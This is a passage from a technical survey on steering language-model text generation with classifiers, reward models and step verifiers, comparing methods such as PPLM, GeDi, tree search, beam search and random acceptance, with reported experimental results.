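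No text loses a token, but a copy of a text that went right can replace one that went wrong. This also makes late information useful. With the scorer that is one step late, a text has weight 1.46 if its previous digit was a 1 and 0.54 if it was a 0, so the next draw is more likely to pick a text with the 1.

The number of texts limits this form of recovery. After many rounds, all the surviving texts may share the same early prefix, and later scores can't bring back the alternatives, whereas VGB can delete tokens all the way back to the root. This is a drawback for long outputs, which may require carrying more texts, as reported earlier. However, a particle method can extend its texts in parallel, while VGB makes one move at a time. VGB takes 393 steps to write 17 tokens, and a particle method could use about as many steps to write 23 texts of that length.

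Rohatgi and colleagues cite Puri and colleagues (2025), who applied a particle method to language models, as evidence that sampling makes more robust use of imperfect verifiers than maximising the score. They also construct a case in which beam search, which always keeps the highest-scoring prefixes, fails even with a perfect scorer. Each text has 20 binary digits. The reward is about 0.002 if the first digit is 1, but if the first digit is 0, the reward is 1 when the last ten digits are all 0 and 0 otherwise. The true value of starting with 1 is twice that of starting with 0, so a beam of up to 512 prefixes drops every text that could earn the larger reward. Sampling from the target distribution earns at least 1/3 on average.

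### The fastest way to one good answer

VGB samples from a distribution, but users often need only one correct answer. In *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026) study how to reach one in the fewest steps when a search may resume from any earlier partial solution. They prove that the best strategy needs to remember only the partial solution with the fewest expected steps remaining. The search generates a continuation from that partial solution. If the continuation has fewer expected steps remaining, the search proceeds from there. Otherwise, it discards the continuation and tries again. The resulting tree is a single path with discarded attempts branching off it, like the caterpillar in the title.

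In one of their examples, a solution needs n correct steps, and each attempt at a step has a 50% chance of ending in a dead end. For n = 20, a search that never goes back succeeds about once in a million runs, while the best strategy, which can go back, needs 40 steps on average.

The strategy relies on knowing exactly how many steps remain. If the estimates have independent random errors, averaging repeated estimates keeps the computation polynomial, but that condition is doubtful for a trained scorer, which gives the same wrong answer every time. If the errors can follow any pattern within a fixed percentage, the computation can be exponential. VGB tolerates any errors within a factor κ, but its scorer estimates something other than the number of remaining steps. With 1,000 steps to go, a 10% error in that number amounts to 100 steps, enough to hide a long wrong turn. In the three-letter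 task, each further safe letter multiplies the true value that VGB's scorer estimates by 1.5, so a 10% error amounts to less than one letter.

Azarmehr and colleagues tested a more cautious variant that can resume from any earlier partial solution, preferring those that look closest to the goal. GPT-4 both generated and scored the steps. On 100 problems of making 24 from four numbers, the better of two runs succeeded 81% of the time, using 15,300 tokens on average. Tree-of-Thoughts, a search that expands several partial solutions level by level, succeeded 74% of the time, using 19,200 tokens. On 20 small crosswords, the new method solved three and a shortened version of Tree-of-Thoughts solved one. The results favour selective rewinding, but the experiments were small and did not include the theorem's single-path strategy.

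### When going back does not help

Revision can't correct a wrong final score. If a reward model gives higher scores to finished texts that people dislike, VGB will produce them in the proportions the reward model implies, and a longer run only matches those proportions more closely. As the secret-sequence examples described earlier show, revision also can't efficiently find a path that the scores do not reveal, whatever the order in which it adds and deletes tokens.

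Early mistakes are a problem for any method that deletes only from the end, because it has to remove everything written since. Jeon and colleagues gave different versions of VGB finished but faulty bracket strings to repair. The left-to-right version repaired 25.6% of them with 128 moves on average, or 80.9% with momentum. The version that can change any position repaired 99.4% with 30 moves. Ordinary language models write from left to right and don't have the freedom to change any position.

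A search can also use up its attempts on continuations that are valid but don't lead to a solution. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving*, analyse this for programs that search for mathematical proofs and can return to earlier steps. If a proof needs L steps, the search is allowed N attempts, and each wrong turn takes up c attempts before the search returns, the search does about as well as one with L + (N − L)/c attempts whose wrong turns take up only one each. For a 16-step proof, 256 attempts and wrong turns that take up eight attempts, this is equivalent to 46 attempts. A scorer that recognises a bad continuation several steps late therefore increases the number of attempts that revision takes, even when it eventually leads the search back.

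## Do attribute classifiers fail on the text they steer?

Backtracking and look-ahead help only if the scorer still distinguishes good prefixes from bad ones during steering. Attribute classifiers are useful for checking this because researchers have steered language models with them since before 2020. To test for drift directly, a researcher could collect steered prefixes and base-model prefixes of the same length. The base model would complete each prefix many times, and a separate judge would label the completions to estimate the prefix's true value. If there is drift, the relative gap between score and true value would be larger for steered prefixes than for base-model prefixes.

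The main experiments with attribute classifiers measured how often finished texts had the attribute, not whether the classifier failed on the text it steered. A low success rate could come from drift, too much weight on the scorer, or a classifier that is wrong even on ordinary text.

### Three ways to use a classifier

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, steered GPT-2 by changing its hidden states. GPT-2 stores a set of vectors for every token it has processed and predicts the next token from them. At each step, their method, PPLM, works as follows:

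1. GPT-2 makes a provisional prediction of the next token, and the classifier rates the text with that prediction added.
2. PPLM computes the gradient of the attribute's log-probability, which is the direction in which a small change to the stored vectors would raise the rating fastest.
3. It moves the vectors a small step in that direction, usually 3 to 10 times. A penalty on the KL divergence from the original prediction limits the change.
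4. GPT-2 predicts again from the altered vectors, and PPLM blends this prediction with the original one and samples a token.

The tokens already written do not change. The sentiment classifier is a single layer that takes GPT-2's averaged hidden states as input and was trained on labelled sentences.

*GeDi* gets its classifier from a language model with 345 million parameters that has learned to write text under a desired or an undesired label. Let ℓ_j be the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that token j has under the two labels. If both labels are equally likely beforehand, the log-odds of the desired label after t tokens are

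(α/t) × (ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_t),

where α is a learned constant. Two passes of the small model give this value for every token in the vocabulary at once, whereas an ordinary classifier needs a pass for each candidate. Dividing by t worked better for texts of varying length, but it weakens the steering as the text grows. The same difference between two candidates shifts the log-odds a tenth as much at position 100 as at position 10. GeDi compensates with brute force. It raises the probability of the desired label to the power of 30 before multiplying, and it also removes many of the tokens with a low probability of that label.

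Yang and Klein use the stepwise rule with classifiers trained on prefixes. To keep a text on a topic, their classifier predicts whether a given word will appear later. In one text about space, the steered model first wrote "mysterious ship", although "ship" was not on the topic's word list, and then wrote "Earth", which was.

### What happened to the finished texts

Yang and Klein generated 420 texts of 80 tokens each on seven topics. They measured success by counting related words that were not on the list used for steering, so they did not use the scorer to evaluate its own output. The perplexity comes from a separate language model, and lower values mean more predictable text.

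| Method | Related words per text | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs, as a share of all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 0.22 | 37.1 | 0.78 |
| PPLM | 0.48 | 43.1 | 0.78 |
| Yang and Klein | 0.59 | 40.7 | 0.75 |

Human raters judged 78% of Yang and Klein's steered texts to be on topic, compared with 16% of the unsteered ones, and rated the steered texts slightly more fluent. In the couplet task, however, perplexity rose from 44.3 to 70.9 within a single line, so a large increase does not require many steps. Shakespeare's own lines had a perplexity of 334, which shows that the measure suits verse poorly. Steering translations towards formality raised their average formality from 0.45 to 0.51, according to a classifier trained on a different subject area, and slightly improved their overlap with reference translations.

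Human raters also judged GeDi. On 50 openings of book chapters, they rated the tone of unsteered text 3.18 out of 5, where 5 is the most positive. Steering raised the rating to 3.65 or lowered it to 1.98, depending on the direction, and the texts still read like books. On prompts likely to provoke insults, steering reduced average toxicity from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3, and linguistic quality did not decline.

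Chaffin, Claveau and Kijak (2022), in *PPL-MCTS*, compared these methods with a tree search that looks ahead before it commits to a token. The search repeatedly follows a branch of possible continuations, choosing at each point the token with the highest value of

average score + c × p × √N / (1 + n).

Here p is the language model's probability for the token, n is the number of earlier visits to it, N is the number of visits to its parent, and c is a constant. The formula favours tokens that have scored well and probable tokens that the search has rarely tried. At the end of the branch, the classifier scores the text, either immediately or after the language model has written some more. This score updates the averages along the branch. After 50 rounds, the search writes the token it has visited most and, unlike VGB, never deletes it.

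A separate classifier, trained on different data from the steering classifier, scored 900 texts per method. Each cell below gives the success rate, perplexity, and the overlap between texts. Lower overlap means more variety.

| Method | English reviews, 98 tokens | Tweets with a given emotion, 23 tokens | French reviews, 137 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 89% / 2.8 / 0.66 | 67% / 7.3 / 0.19 | 79% / 8.3 / 0.23 |
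| GeDi | 96% / 5.2 / 0.60 | 88% / 5.6 / 0.68 | 94% / 8.0 / 0.40 |
| Best of 50 samples | 99% / 16.5 / 0.17 | 87% / 11.7 / 0.13 | 92% / 14.3 / 0.12 |
| Tree search | 97% / 5.7 / 0.63 | 84% / 4.8 / 0.37 | 89% / 5.0 / 0.54 |

Success was not lower on the longer texts, but the tweets had eight possible emotions and the reviews only two sentiments, so the table does not isolate the effect of length. It does show that steering towards a broad attribute such as sentiment still works over 137 tokens. Errors also matter less for such an attribute, because one neutral or badly chosen sentence need not change the tone of a whole review. Three French speakers rated GeDi and the tree search about equally for sentiment and readability, but gave best-of-50 only 2.83 out of 5 for readability, against 4.05 for the tree search.

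### Too much weight can look like drift

Steering can ruin a text even without a learned classifier. As a baseline, Yang and Klein added a fixed bonus to a list of topic words at every step. In a trial on a fantasy topic, doubling the bonus from 4 to 8 cut the share of distinct words from 0.33 to 0.04, because the model kept repeating the listed words. Perplexity improved from 34.7 to 14.5, since repetition is easy to predict, so a developer who checked only perplexity and topic words would have missed the problem.

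Dathathri and colleagues saw the same collapse when they steered with a word list. At five times their usual step size, a text about potatoes turned into the word "experiment" over and over. In another example they kept the step size but stopped steering after 20 tokens, and the text became much less repetitive. The harm did build up along the text, but a word list cannot misjudge an unfamiliar prefix, so the feedback probably came from the base model, which tends to repeat what it has just written.

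Extra weight did less damage with a learned classifier. When Yang and Klein raised the strength of topic control from 2 to 8, related words per text rose from 0.49 to 0.76 and perplexity rose from 38.6 to 56.5. The share of distinct word pairs barely changed.

Extra weight on the scorer distorts the output even if the scorer is perfect. Raising the values of prefixes to a power changes the steering, even when the outcome score is 0 or 1 and raising it to a power would leave the target distribution unchanged. Suppose two tokens are equally probable and have true values of 0.55 and 0.50. The stepwise rule gives the better token a probability of 0.524. With a power of 30, as in GeDi, this becomes 0.946, and repeating this over many steps severely narrows the text. The same power turns a 10% error in a score into an error of about 17-fold. To test for drift, an experimenter therefore has to hold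 the weight fixed, preferably at 1.

### Errors on ordinary unfinished text

GeDi's development provides a clear example of a classifier failing on unfinished text. The version for removing toxicity sometimes ended texts mid-sentence. Its developers thought this probably happened because the classifier could not be confident that a text was harmless until it ended, so steering favoured ending early. They fixed this by adding a constant that makes "non-toxic" the more likely label from the start. Ordinary prefixes can cause this error, because any unfinished sentence might still turn toxic.

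Dathathri and colleagues also tried the stepwise rule with their sentiment classifier. A separate classifier labeled 52.2% of the resulting texts as having the intended sentiment, the same share as without steering. Human raters also found little effect. Drift cannot explain this failure, since the steering hardly changed the text. A classifier trained on whole sentences may give too little guidance about which word should come next.

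The quality of the classifier on ordinary text can strongly affect steering. GeDi's training combines the usual loss for predicting text with a loss for telling the two labels apart. Chaffin and colleagues ran the method with and without this second loss. Under the same steering rule, success on the tweets was 88% with it and 54% without it. On the English reviews, it made no difference.

Success also rose, from 89% to 95%, when the tree search let the language model write ten more tokens before the classifier scored a French review. Most of the gain came from the first few tokens. *To Beam Or Not To Beam* (2021), which steers with a classifier that separates human from machine text, likewise assumes that the classifier becomes more accurate as a text grows. A longer text gives the classifier more evidence, but steering may also have made that evidence less like the classifier's training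 data.

### Signs of drift and evidence against it

Chaffin and colleagues state that with short-sighted decoding, classification errors will make the text "deviate further and further". This claim is their motive for tree search, but their experiments do not test it separately. Dathathri and colleagues warn more specifically that without a pull back towards the base model, PPLM quickly produces unrealistic text that the classifier rates highly. Drift would work this way, but a strong weight is also part of the cause here, because PPLM actively searches for changes that raise the rating.

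Experiments on detecting machine-written text make it plausible that attribute classifiers become less accurate on the text they steer. In *Real or Fake?* (2019), classifiers were almost 100% accurate on text from the kind of generator they had trained on. On text from other generators and subject areas, the best classifier did much better than chance but worse than a simple word-frequency model did on text similar to its training data. So a classifier's accuracy can depend heavily on what produced the text. But these classifiers were trained to detect traces of the generator itself, and changing the generator affects those traces more directly than it affects sentiment or topic.

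Other results suggest that attribute classifiers can work on steered text. Yang and Klein's training data contained essentially no correct couplets, but steering produced many. They used separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and sentence endings, and examples of each property on its own were presumably common enough to learn from.

PPLM provides a rough check on finished texts because its classifier can also select the best of ten samples. Human raters judged 90 texts per method.

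| Method | Intended sentiment, human raters | Intended sentiment, separate classifier | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 19.3% | 52.2% | 3.54 |
| Unsteered, best of 10 | 41.5% | 62.2% | 3.65 |
| Steered | 39.6% | 64.4% | 2.79 |
| Steered, best of 10 | 73.7% | 78.8% | 3.29 |

If every sample had the same independent chance of success, a perfect judge would have raised the human-rated success rate to about 88% without steering and above 99% with it. The classifier achieved about a third of the possible gain on unsteered texts and more than half on steered ones, so there is no sign that it became worse on the texts it had steered. The comparison is crude because the chance of success varies with the prompt and the method also discarded repetitive samples. It also doesn't test the classifier on prefixes.

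In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and Pasunuru (2023) argue that earlier tree searches scored partial texts differently in use than in training. They reduce this mismatch by steering with a value model left over from reinforcement learning, which improved finished texts on four tasks compared with using the trained language model alone. The bracket experiment by Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) is the most informative about prefixes. Their scorer's ratings fell soon after a fatal mistake, so on those steered prefixes the scorer mostly registered mistakes late rather than missing them. However, strings of brackets are much simpler than prose, and the work covered here includes no comparable result for an attribute classifier over thousands of tokens.

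### Guidance in image diffusion models

Image generators also use classifiers over many steps. Chang and colleagues place GeDi and Yang and Klein's method in the same family as classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) used for images. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image remains. For this it learns, at every noise level s, the gradient of log p_s(x), the direction in which a noisy image x becomes more probable. Bayes' rule then gives the direction for a chosen class, such as "dog":

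∇ log p_s(x | dog) = ∇ log p_s(x) + ∇ log p_s(dog | x).

The last term comes from the classifier. If the classifier overrates all nearby images by the same factor, the gradient doesn't change, just as a common factor cancels in stepwise steering.

An ordinary image classifier would be of little use in the early steps, when the image is mostly noise, so developers train a noise-aware one. They add a random amount of noise to each labelled image and train the classifier to predict the original label from the noisy image and the noise level. Its ideal output is the average label of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. This average corresponds to the true value of a prefix, and training on noisy images corresponds to Yang and Klein's training on prefixes.

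Training a classifier on noisy images prepares it to score unfinished images, but not necessarily steered ones. With exact gradients, very small steps and a guidance weight of 1, the guided images at each noise level look like noisy images of real dogs, which the classifier has seen in training. A larger weight or accumulated error can make them differ from the training images.

Corrector steps can undo errors left by earlier steps, but not a persistent error in the classifier. Between two reductions in noise, the sampler stays at the same noise level, moves the image a little along the gradient and adds a little fresh noise. Repeating this brings the image closer to the distribution that the gradients describe. Suppose the correct distribution is a one-dimensional normal with mean 0 and variance 1, so that the gradient at x is −x. If each corrector step moves by a tenth of the gradient,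 an initial error in the mean shrinks by 10% per step, and about 12% of it remains after 20 steps. But if the classifier adds a constant error of 0.5 to the gradient, the mean settles at 0.5 however many steps follow. VGB likewise cannot correct errors in the scores of finished texts.

The comparison with image diffusion shows that using an imperfect classifier repeatedly doesn't have to lock in early errors, provided that later steps can change the earlier work. It cannot show how large a text classifier's errors are on steered prefixes. A longer text also isn't equivalent to a larger image, because a developer can choose the number of diffusion steps separately from the image size. Gradients are a useful guide for images because pixels can change by tiny amounts, whereas replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Even in images, revision becomes harder near the end, when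 too little noise remains to turn a cat into a dog.

PPLM borrows from this approach, since its inventors modelled it on an image sampler that follows gradients, but it changes only GPT-2's internal representation of the earlier text and leaves the words unchanged. Text diffusion models do not always allow revision either. The masked models that Jeon and colleagues steered normally keep each token once they fill it in.

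## Does harder steering by reward models and step verifiers make errors worse?

Sentiment and topic are often clear halfway through a text, but helpfulness and correctness are harder to judge early because a response that begins well can still end in a wrong answer. Developers who steer for helpfulness or correctness with reward models or step verifiers can steer harder by giving the scorer more weight relative to the base model or by using it to select from more candidates.

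### Reward models that learned from finished answers

Training on pairs of finished responses raises a reward model's score for the response that people preferred and lowers its score for the other. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, used such a model to steer individual tokens. At each step, their method takes the tokens that the base model ranks highest, usually ten of them, and gives each token t the score

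log p(t | prefix) + w × r(prefix + t),

where p is the base model's probability, r is the reward and w is the weight on the reward. The main version always picks the token with the highest score. If the method samples instead, it follows the rule for stepwise steering, with the exponential of w × r in place of the true value.

The base model was LLaMA-7B, further trained on preferred responses, and the reward model identified the preferred response in 74.6% of held-out pairs. With a reward weight of w = 1.5, steering raised the average reward by 19.6% over greedy decoding, and GPT-4 rated the steered response at least as good as the greedy one in 64.3% of comparisons. As Khanov and colleagues increased w, the average reward rose at first and then fell. At high weights, the responses became less similar in meaning to their prompts.

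The same reward model steered the text and evaluated it at the end, yet the fragments it scored highly led to finished texts that it scored lower. This fall in reward suggests that harder steering did more than exploit errors in the model's scores of finished texts, because that alone should have kept the measured reward rising. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large weight favours short-term reward.

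Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, proved that a reward model trained only on finished responses can fit its data perfectly and still give any score to a fragment, because the training loss depends only on the scores of finished responses. In an extreme case, every fragment scores zero, and steering has no effect until the last token. Trained networks may still score fragments sensibly, since a network that has learned to recognise an insult in a finished response will probably recognise it in an unfinished one too.

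Controlled decoding (Mudgal and colleagues) avoids the mismatch because its scorer learns to predict the final reward of the base model's own completions, but this requires new completions for every new base model. Rashid and colleagues instead reuse the preference data. They cut both responses in a pair to the same length and train the reward model to score the opening of the preferred response higher. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the difference between the scores of two openings becomes the log-odds that people prefer a response with the first opening to one with the second.

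These scores differ from the true values that steering needs because they depend on how the responses in the preference data continue, not on how the base model would continue. Steering with them also means that the token probabilities no longer come from a single target distribution over whole texts. Rashid and colleagues prove that the probability of the token at position i is proportional to a ratio of two policies, one for texts of length i and one for texts of length i − 1, and these generally belong to different targets. Deriving the token probabilities from a single target would require summing over all possible continuations.

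They tested the repair on three tasks, scoring 100 outputs per method with a reward model that had not been used for the token-by-token steering. The table shows the average reward.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| Khanov and colleagues | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
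| Rashid and colleagues | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best of 10 finished responses | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

Training on fragments clearly helped with summaries. In dialogue, the improvement over the method of Khanov and colleagues was smaller than the standard error of either figure. Best-of-10, which scores only finished responses, did much better than every token-by-token steering method on dialogue and general instructions, and GPT-4 also preferred its responses on both. Controlled decoding had the lowest average of the three steering methods on every task, even though its scorer is the only one trained to estimate the right target, the base model's future reward. That training did not make up for whatever errors remained in the scorer.

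Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, found that a reward model's score for an unfinished response can be informative about its score for the finished one. They had Llama-3.1-8B respond to 50 prompts about helpful and harmless behaviour, writing up to 128 tokens in blocks of 32. The correlation between the two scores was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. They do not say whether the responses were steered, so the result cannot show whether the scores remain informative under steering.

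Neither figure is easy to interpret as a measure of accuracy. If the four blocks contribute equally and independently to the final reward, even a perfect judge of the text so far would reach a correlation of only 0.50 after one block and 0.87 after three, so 0.51 is not a sign of a poor scorer. The 0.97 comes from comparing a reward model with itself on texts that are three-quarters the same, so it does not show whether people would agree. Nikulkov's standard reward models, which had to match the preference labels in the data, were close to chance on half responses.

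Quamar and colleagues used their findings to design AdaSearch, which selects from more candidates at the start, where scores vary most. It keeps the best of 64 candidates for the first block, then the best of 32, 16 and 8 for later blocks. With Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4.1 rated the result above unsteered text in 81% of cases. The rate was 76% with 30 candidates for every block and 73% with the schedule reversed. Heavier selection on early blocks therefore helped, even though their scores were the least predictive of the final reward.

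The mismatch persists in recent systems. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) train step-level scorers for tasks with clear steps, but for general question answering they still score partial responses with a reward model trained on complete ones. They found that guided search helped most where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics.

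### Why the highest score is usually too high

Choosing from more candidates causes a separate problem, because the highest score overstates the candidate's true value by more. Suppose every candidate has a true value of 0.5 and the scorer's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. A single candidate's score averages 0.50, the highest of four scores averages 0.60, the highest of 16 averages 0.68, and the highest of 64 averages 0.73. The candidates are no better, but a larger pool is likely to contain a larger overestimate, and taking the maximum selects it.

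Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, applied this reasoning to beam search over the steps of a solution. In their model, one of n candidates is correct and its true quality exceeds that of the others by Δ. All scores have normal errors with standard deviation σ. The best score among the wrong candidates is then too high by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)), and it catches up with the average score of the correct candidate at about

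n = 1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²)).

This is about 8 candidates if Δ is twice σ and about 91 if Δ is three times σ, so a moderately better scorer can support a much wider search.

Dalal and colleagues expect search to become harmful beyond this point, but their model doesn't imply that. When Δ equals σ, the point comes at fewer than three candidates. Yet with 16 candidates, the correct one has the highest score 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random choice. This probability falls as n grows because the model allows only one correct candidate in a pool of any size. If the base model keeps producing correct candidates at the same rate, a larger pool makes the highest-scoring candidate more likely to be correct. This is because a higher score is always stronger evidence of correctness when scoring errors are normally distributed with equal variance.

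A larger pool becomes harmful if the scorer greatly overrates a rare kind of wrong candidate. In this invented example, half of the base model's proposed steps are correct and score 0.80, another 49% are wrong and score 0.30, and the remaining 1% are wrong but score 0.95.

| Candidates per step | Chance that the chosen step is correct | Chance that ten steps in a row are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
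| 4 | 90% | 36% |
| 8 | 92% | 43% |
| 16 | 85% | 20% |
| 64 | 53% | 0.2% |

As the number of candidates grows, the main risk shifts from having no correct candidate to having at least one deceptive one, since the scorer will choose a deceptive candidate even if there is only one. A developer could easily overlook this flaw because deceptive candidates add only about 0.009 to the scorer's mean squared error.

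The second column shows selection error at one step. The third shows how it accumulates if the scorer is equally accurate at every step and a wrong step ruins the solution. Going from 8 to 16 candidates raises the error at one step by only seven percentage points but more than halves the chance of getting ten steps right. Drift would be a further effect, in which earlier choices lead to prefixes where deceptive candidates make up more than 1% of the proposals.

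### Wide search compared with repeated sampling

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested wide search with the base models Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). At each step, beam search generates K candidate partial solutions, keeps the b with the highest scores and continues each in K/b ways. The researchers compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the base model writes complete solutions independently, without a scorer. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution.

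The study used two kinds of scorer. A value model estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer from a partial solution, and a step verifier judges whether the latest step is correct.

In the first experiment, the number of surviving paths grew from 1 to 32, with eight candidates per path. With a single finished solution, search was clearly better than repeated sampling. On GSM8K, search with the step verifier led by more than 20 percentage points at first, but it had fallen behind by 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, search with the value model lost its lead at four solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. Search fell behind even though it generated about eight times as many candidate steps as repeated sampling.

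The table shows the coverage of search minus the coverage of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH. In the last two rows, the training data left out the difficulty level used in the test.

| Difficulty | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Step verifier, 1 solution | Step verifier, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
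| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, not in training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

So search lost the most on hard and unfamiliar problems, where it should be most useful. The step verifier may have done worse than the value model partly because of its training data, which Yu and colleagues describe as noisy and missing some labels.

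Coverage favours repeated sampling, however, because its 32 solutions are independent, whereas the surviving paths of a beam may share most of their steps. Coverage matters when an exact check can pick out the correct solution, as with computer-checked proofs. A user who receives a single answer without such a check may still be better off with search. Adding survivors doesn't make selection stricter, because the search keeps one candidate in eight throughout.

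The second experiment did make selection stricter, by generating more candidates while keeping the number of survivors at eight. Coverage did not improve, and in some settings it fell.

To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined searches that used the value model to keep eight of 64 candidates at each step. They had the base model complete every candidate 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and counted a candidate as valid if any completion reached the correct answer. In 84% to 89% of the failures on GSM8K and 77% to 80% of those on MATH, the search had valid candidates at some step but discarded all of them. For the levels missing from training, the figures were 84% and 81%. In the other failures, the base model produced no valid candidates at some step.

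These are shares of failed problems, so they don't measure how often a typical selection goes wrong. The validity test is also lenient. A partial solution with only a 5% chance of success passes it 56% of the time when the base model gets 16 attempts, so some of the discarded paths were unlikely to succeed.

The researchers also looked at the first selection alone, with up to 256 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had a valid path among them, but the scorers kept one only slightly more often, no more often, or less often. No earlier choice had affected these candidates, so neither accumulation nor drift can explain the result. At least part of the weakness of wide search therefore comes from ordinary selection error at a single step.

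Better scorers can make wider search worthwhile, at least over a small range. Dalal and colleagues ran beam search on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, keeping one to four paths at each step and generating as many continuations of each. When three models with seven or eight billion parameters ranked their own partial solutions by perplexity, searching with four paths barely changed accuracy for one model and lowered it by 5.4 and 3.9 points for the others. With a trained step verifier instead, the same search raised accuracy by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points. Perplexity isn't designed to measure correctness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise in the scorer. The widest search used 16 candidates per step, too few to show whether the verifier would also fail in a wider search.

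*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared search with best-of-8 on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using a single answer per problem. The base model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with the step verifier developed for it. Best-of-8 was correct on 72.7% of problems and the best beam search on 71.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant, although beam search generated far more text. When the search kept only one path, raising the number of candidates per step from 6 to 20 changed accuracy from 71.6% to 71.2%. At least one of the base model's eight independent solutions was correct on 79.8% of problems.

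In the same study, the verifier's score correlated with the correctness of the final answer at about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Cinquin and colleagues conclude that the verifier is less reliable early on. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because the outcome is less settled earlier in a solution and even the true value would predict it less well. The correlations are also not a test for drift, because none of these experiments compared the verifier's errors on steered and unsteered partial solutions.

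### When beam search fails with exact scores

In the earlier example from Rohatgi and colleagues, beam search fails even with a perfect scorer, so overrating does not cause the failure. Texts that begin with 1 fill the beam because their average reward is about 0.002, compared with 0.001 for texts that begin with 0. But only texts that begin with 0 and end in ten 0s can earn the full reward of 1.

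The scores are correct averages over the base model's completions, but beam search does not complete texts as the base model does. It could steer the last ten digits towards 0 once it reached them. If each prefix were scored by the best reward still reachable from it, an opening 0 would score 1, an opening 1 would score 0.002, and beam search would succeed. Cinquin and colleagues define value this way, as whether any continuation leads to a correct solution. Verifiers trained on the base model's completions instead estimate the average reward of those completions, so they are mismatched to a search for the highest reward even without training error.

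This failure is also milder than being misled by overrated candidates. Beam search scores 0.002, slightly more than the base model's average of about 0.0015. Choosing the highest exact value therefore does no worse here than leaving the base model unsteered, but it discards unlikely openings that lead to the best texts.

### Choosing at random in proportion to the scores

If strict ranking discards good paths, a search can instead draw survivors at random, with better odds for higher-scoring candidates. Yu and colleagues tested this by selecting eight survivors from 64 candidates, with a temperature setting that controlled how much the scores mattered. At the highest temperature, a candidate with a score of 1 was only about 10% more likely to be drawn than one with a score of 0. Even this nearly random choice kept at least one valid path more often than strict ranking did, by 1.6 points on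 GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on both levels missing from training. This measure favors variety because only one of the eight survivors has to be valid. The researchers measured single selections and did not run complete searches with random choice.

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, built a complete method on random acceptance:

1. The base model proposes the next step of a solution.
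2. A step verifier estimates the probability V that the step is correct, and a second scorer estimates the probability Q that the base model will reach the right answer from there.
3. The method accepts the step with probability (V × Q)^α. Otherwise the base model proposes another, up to five in all.
4. If the method has rejected all five, it picks one of them at random, giving better odds to higher scores.
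5. Five solutions written independently in this way vote on the final answer.

The exponent α sets the strength of the steering. Two steps with V × Q equal to 0.81 and 0.72 have acceptance probabilities of 81% and 72% at α = 1, but 12% and 4% at α = 10.

The table compares the percentage of correct answers from a small Qwen mathematics model. Both scorers were trained on MATH problems, so the other four benchmarks are less like their training data.

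| Method | MATH | OlympiadBench | Science | Common sense | Logic puzzles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unsteered solution | 70.6 | 33.6 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 44.2 | 47.9 |
| Beam search by V | 77.4 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 38.0 | 46.0 |
| Beam search by Q | 80.1 | 43.8 | 64.8 | 49.9 | 55.0 | 58.7 |
| Random acceptance, α = 10 | 81.1 | 45.0 | 70.3 | 54.5 | 64.5 | 63.1 |

Beam search with the step verifier helped on both mathematics benchmarks but did worse than no steering on the other three. In tests on 100 problems per benchmark, its performance began to decline at about three paths with three candidates each on science questions, and at about five paths with five candidates each on OlympiadBench. This is the clearest evidence here that harder selection by an unreliable scorer can make results worse.

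The same search did much better with Q, so much of the damage came from steering towards the wrong quantity. The step verifier can give a high score to a step that correctly restates the problem but brings the solution no closer. The final choice also caused part of the damage. The average for beam search by V rose from 46.0% to 57.0% when the answer was chosen by a vote among the finished paths instead of taken from the highest-scoring one.

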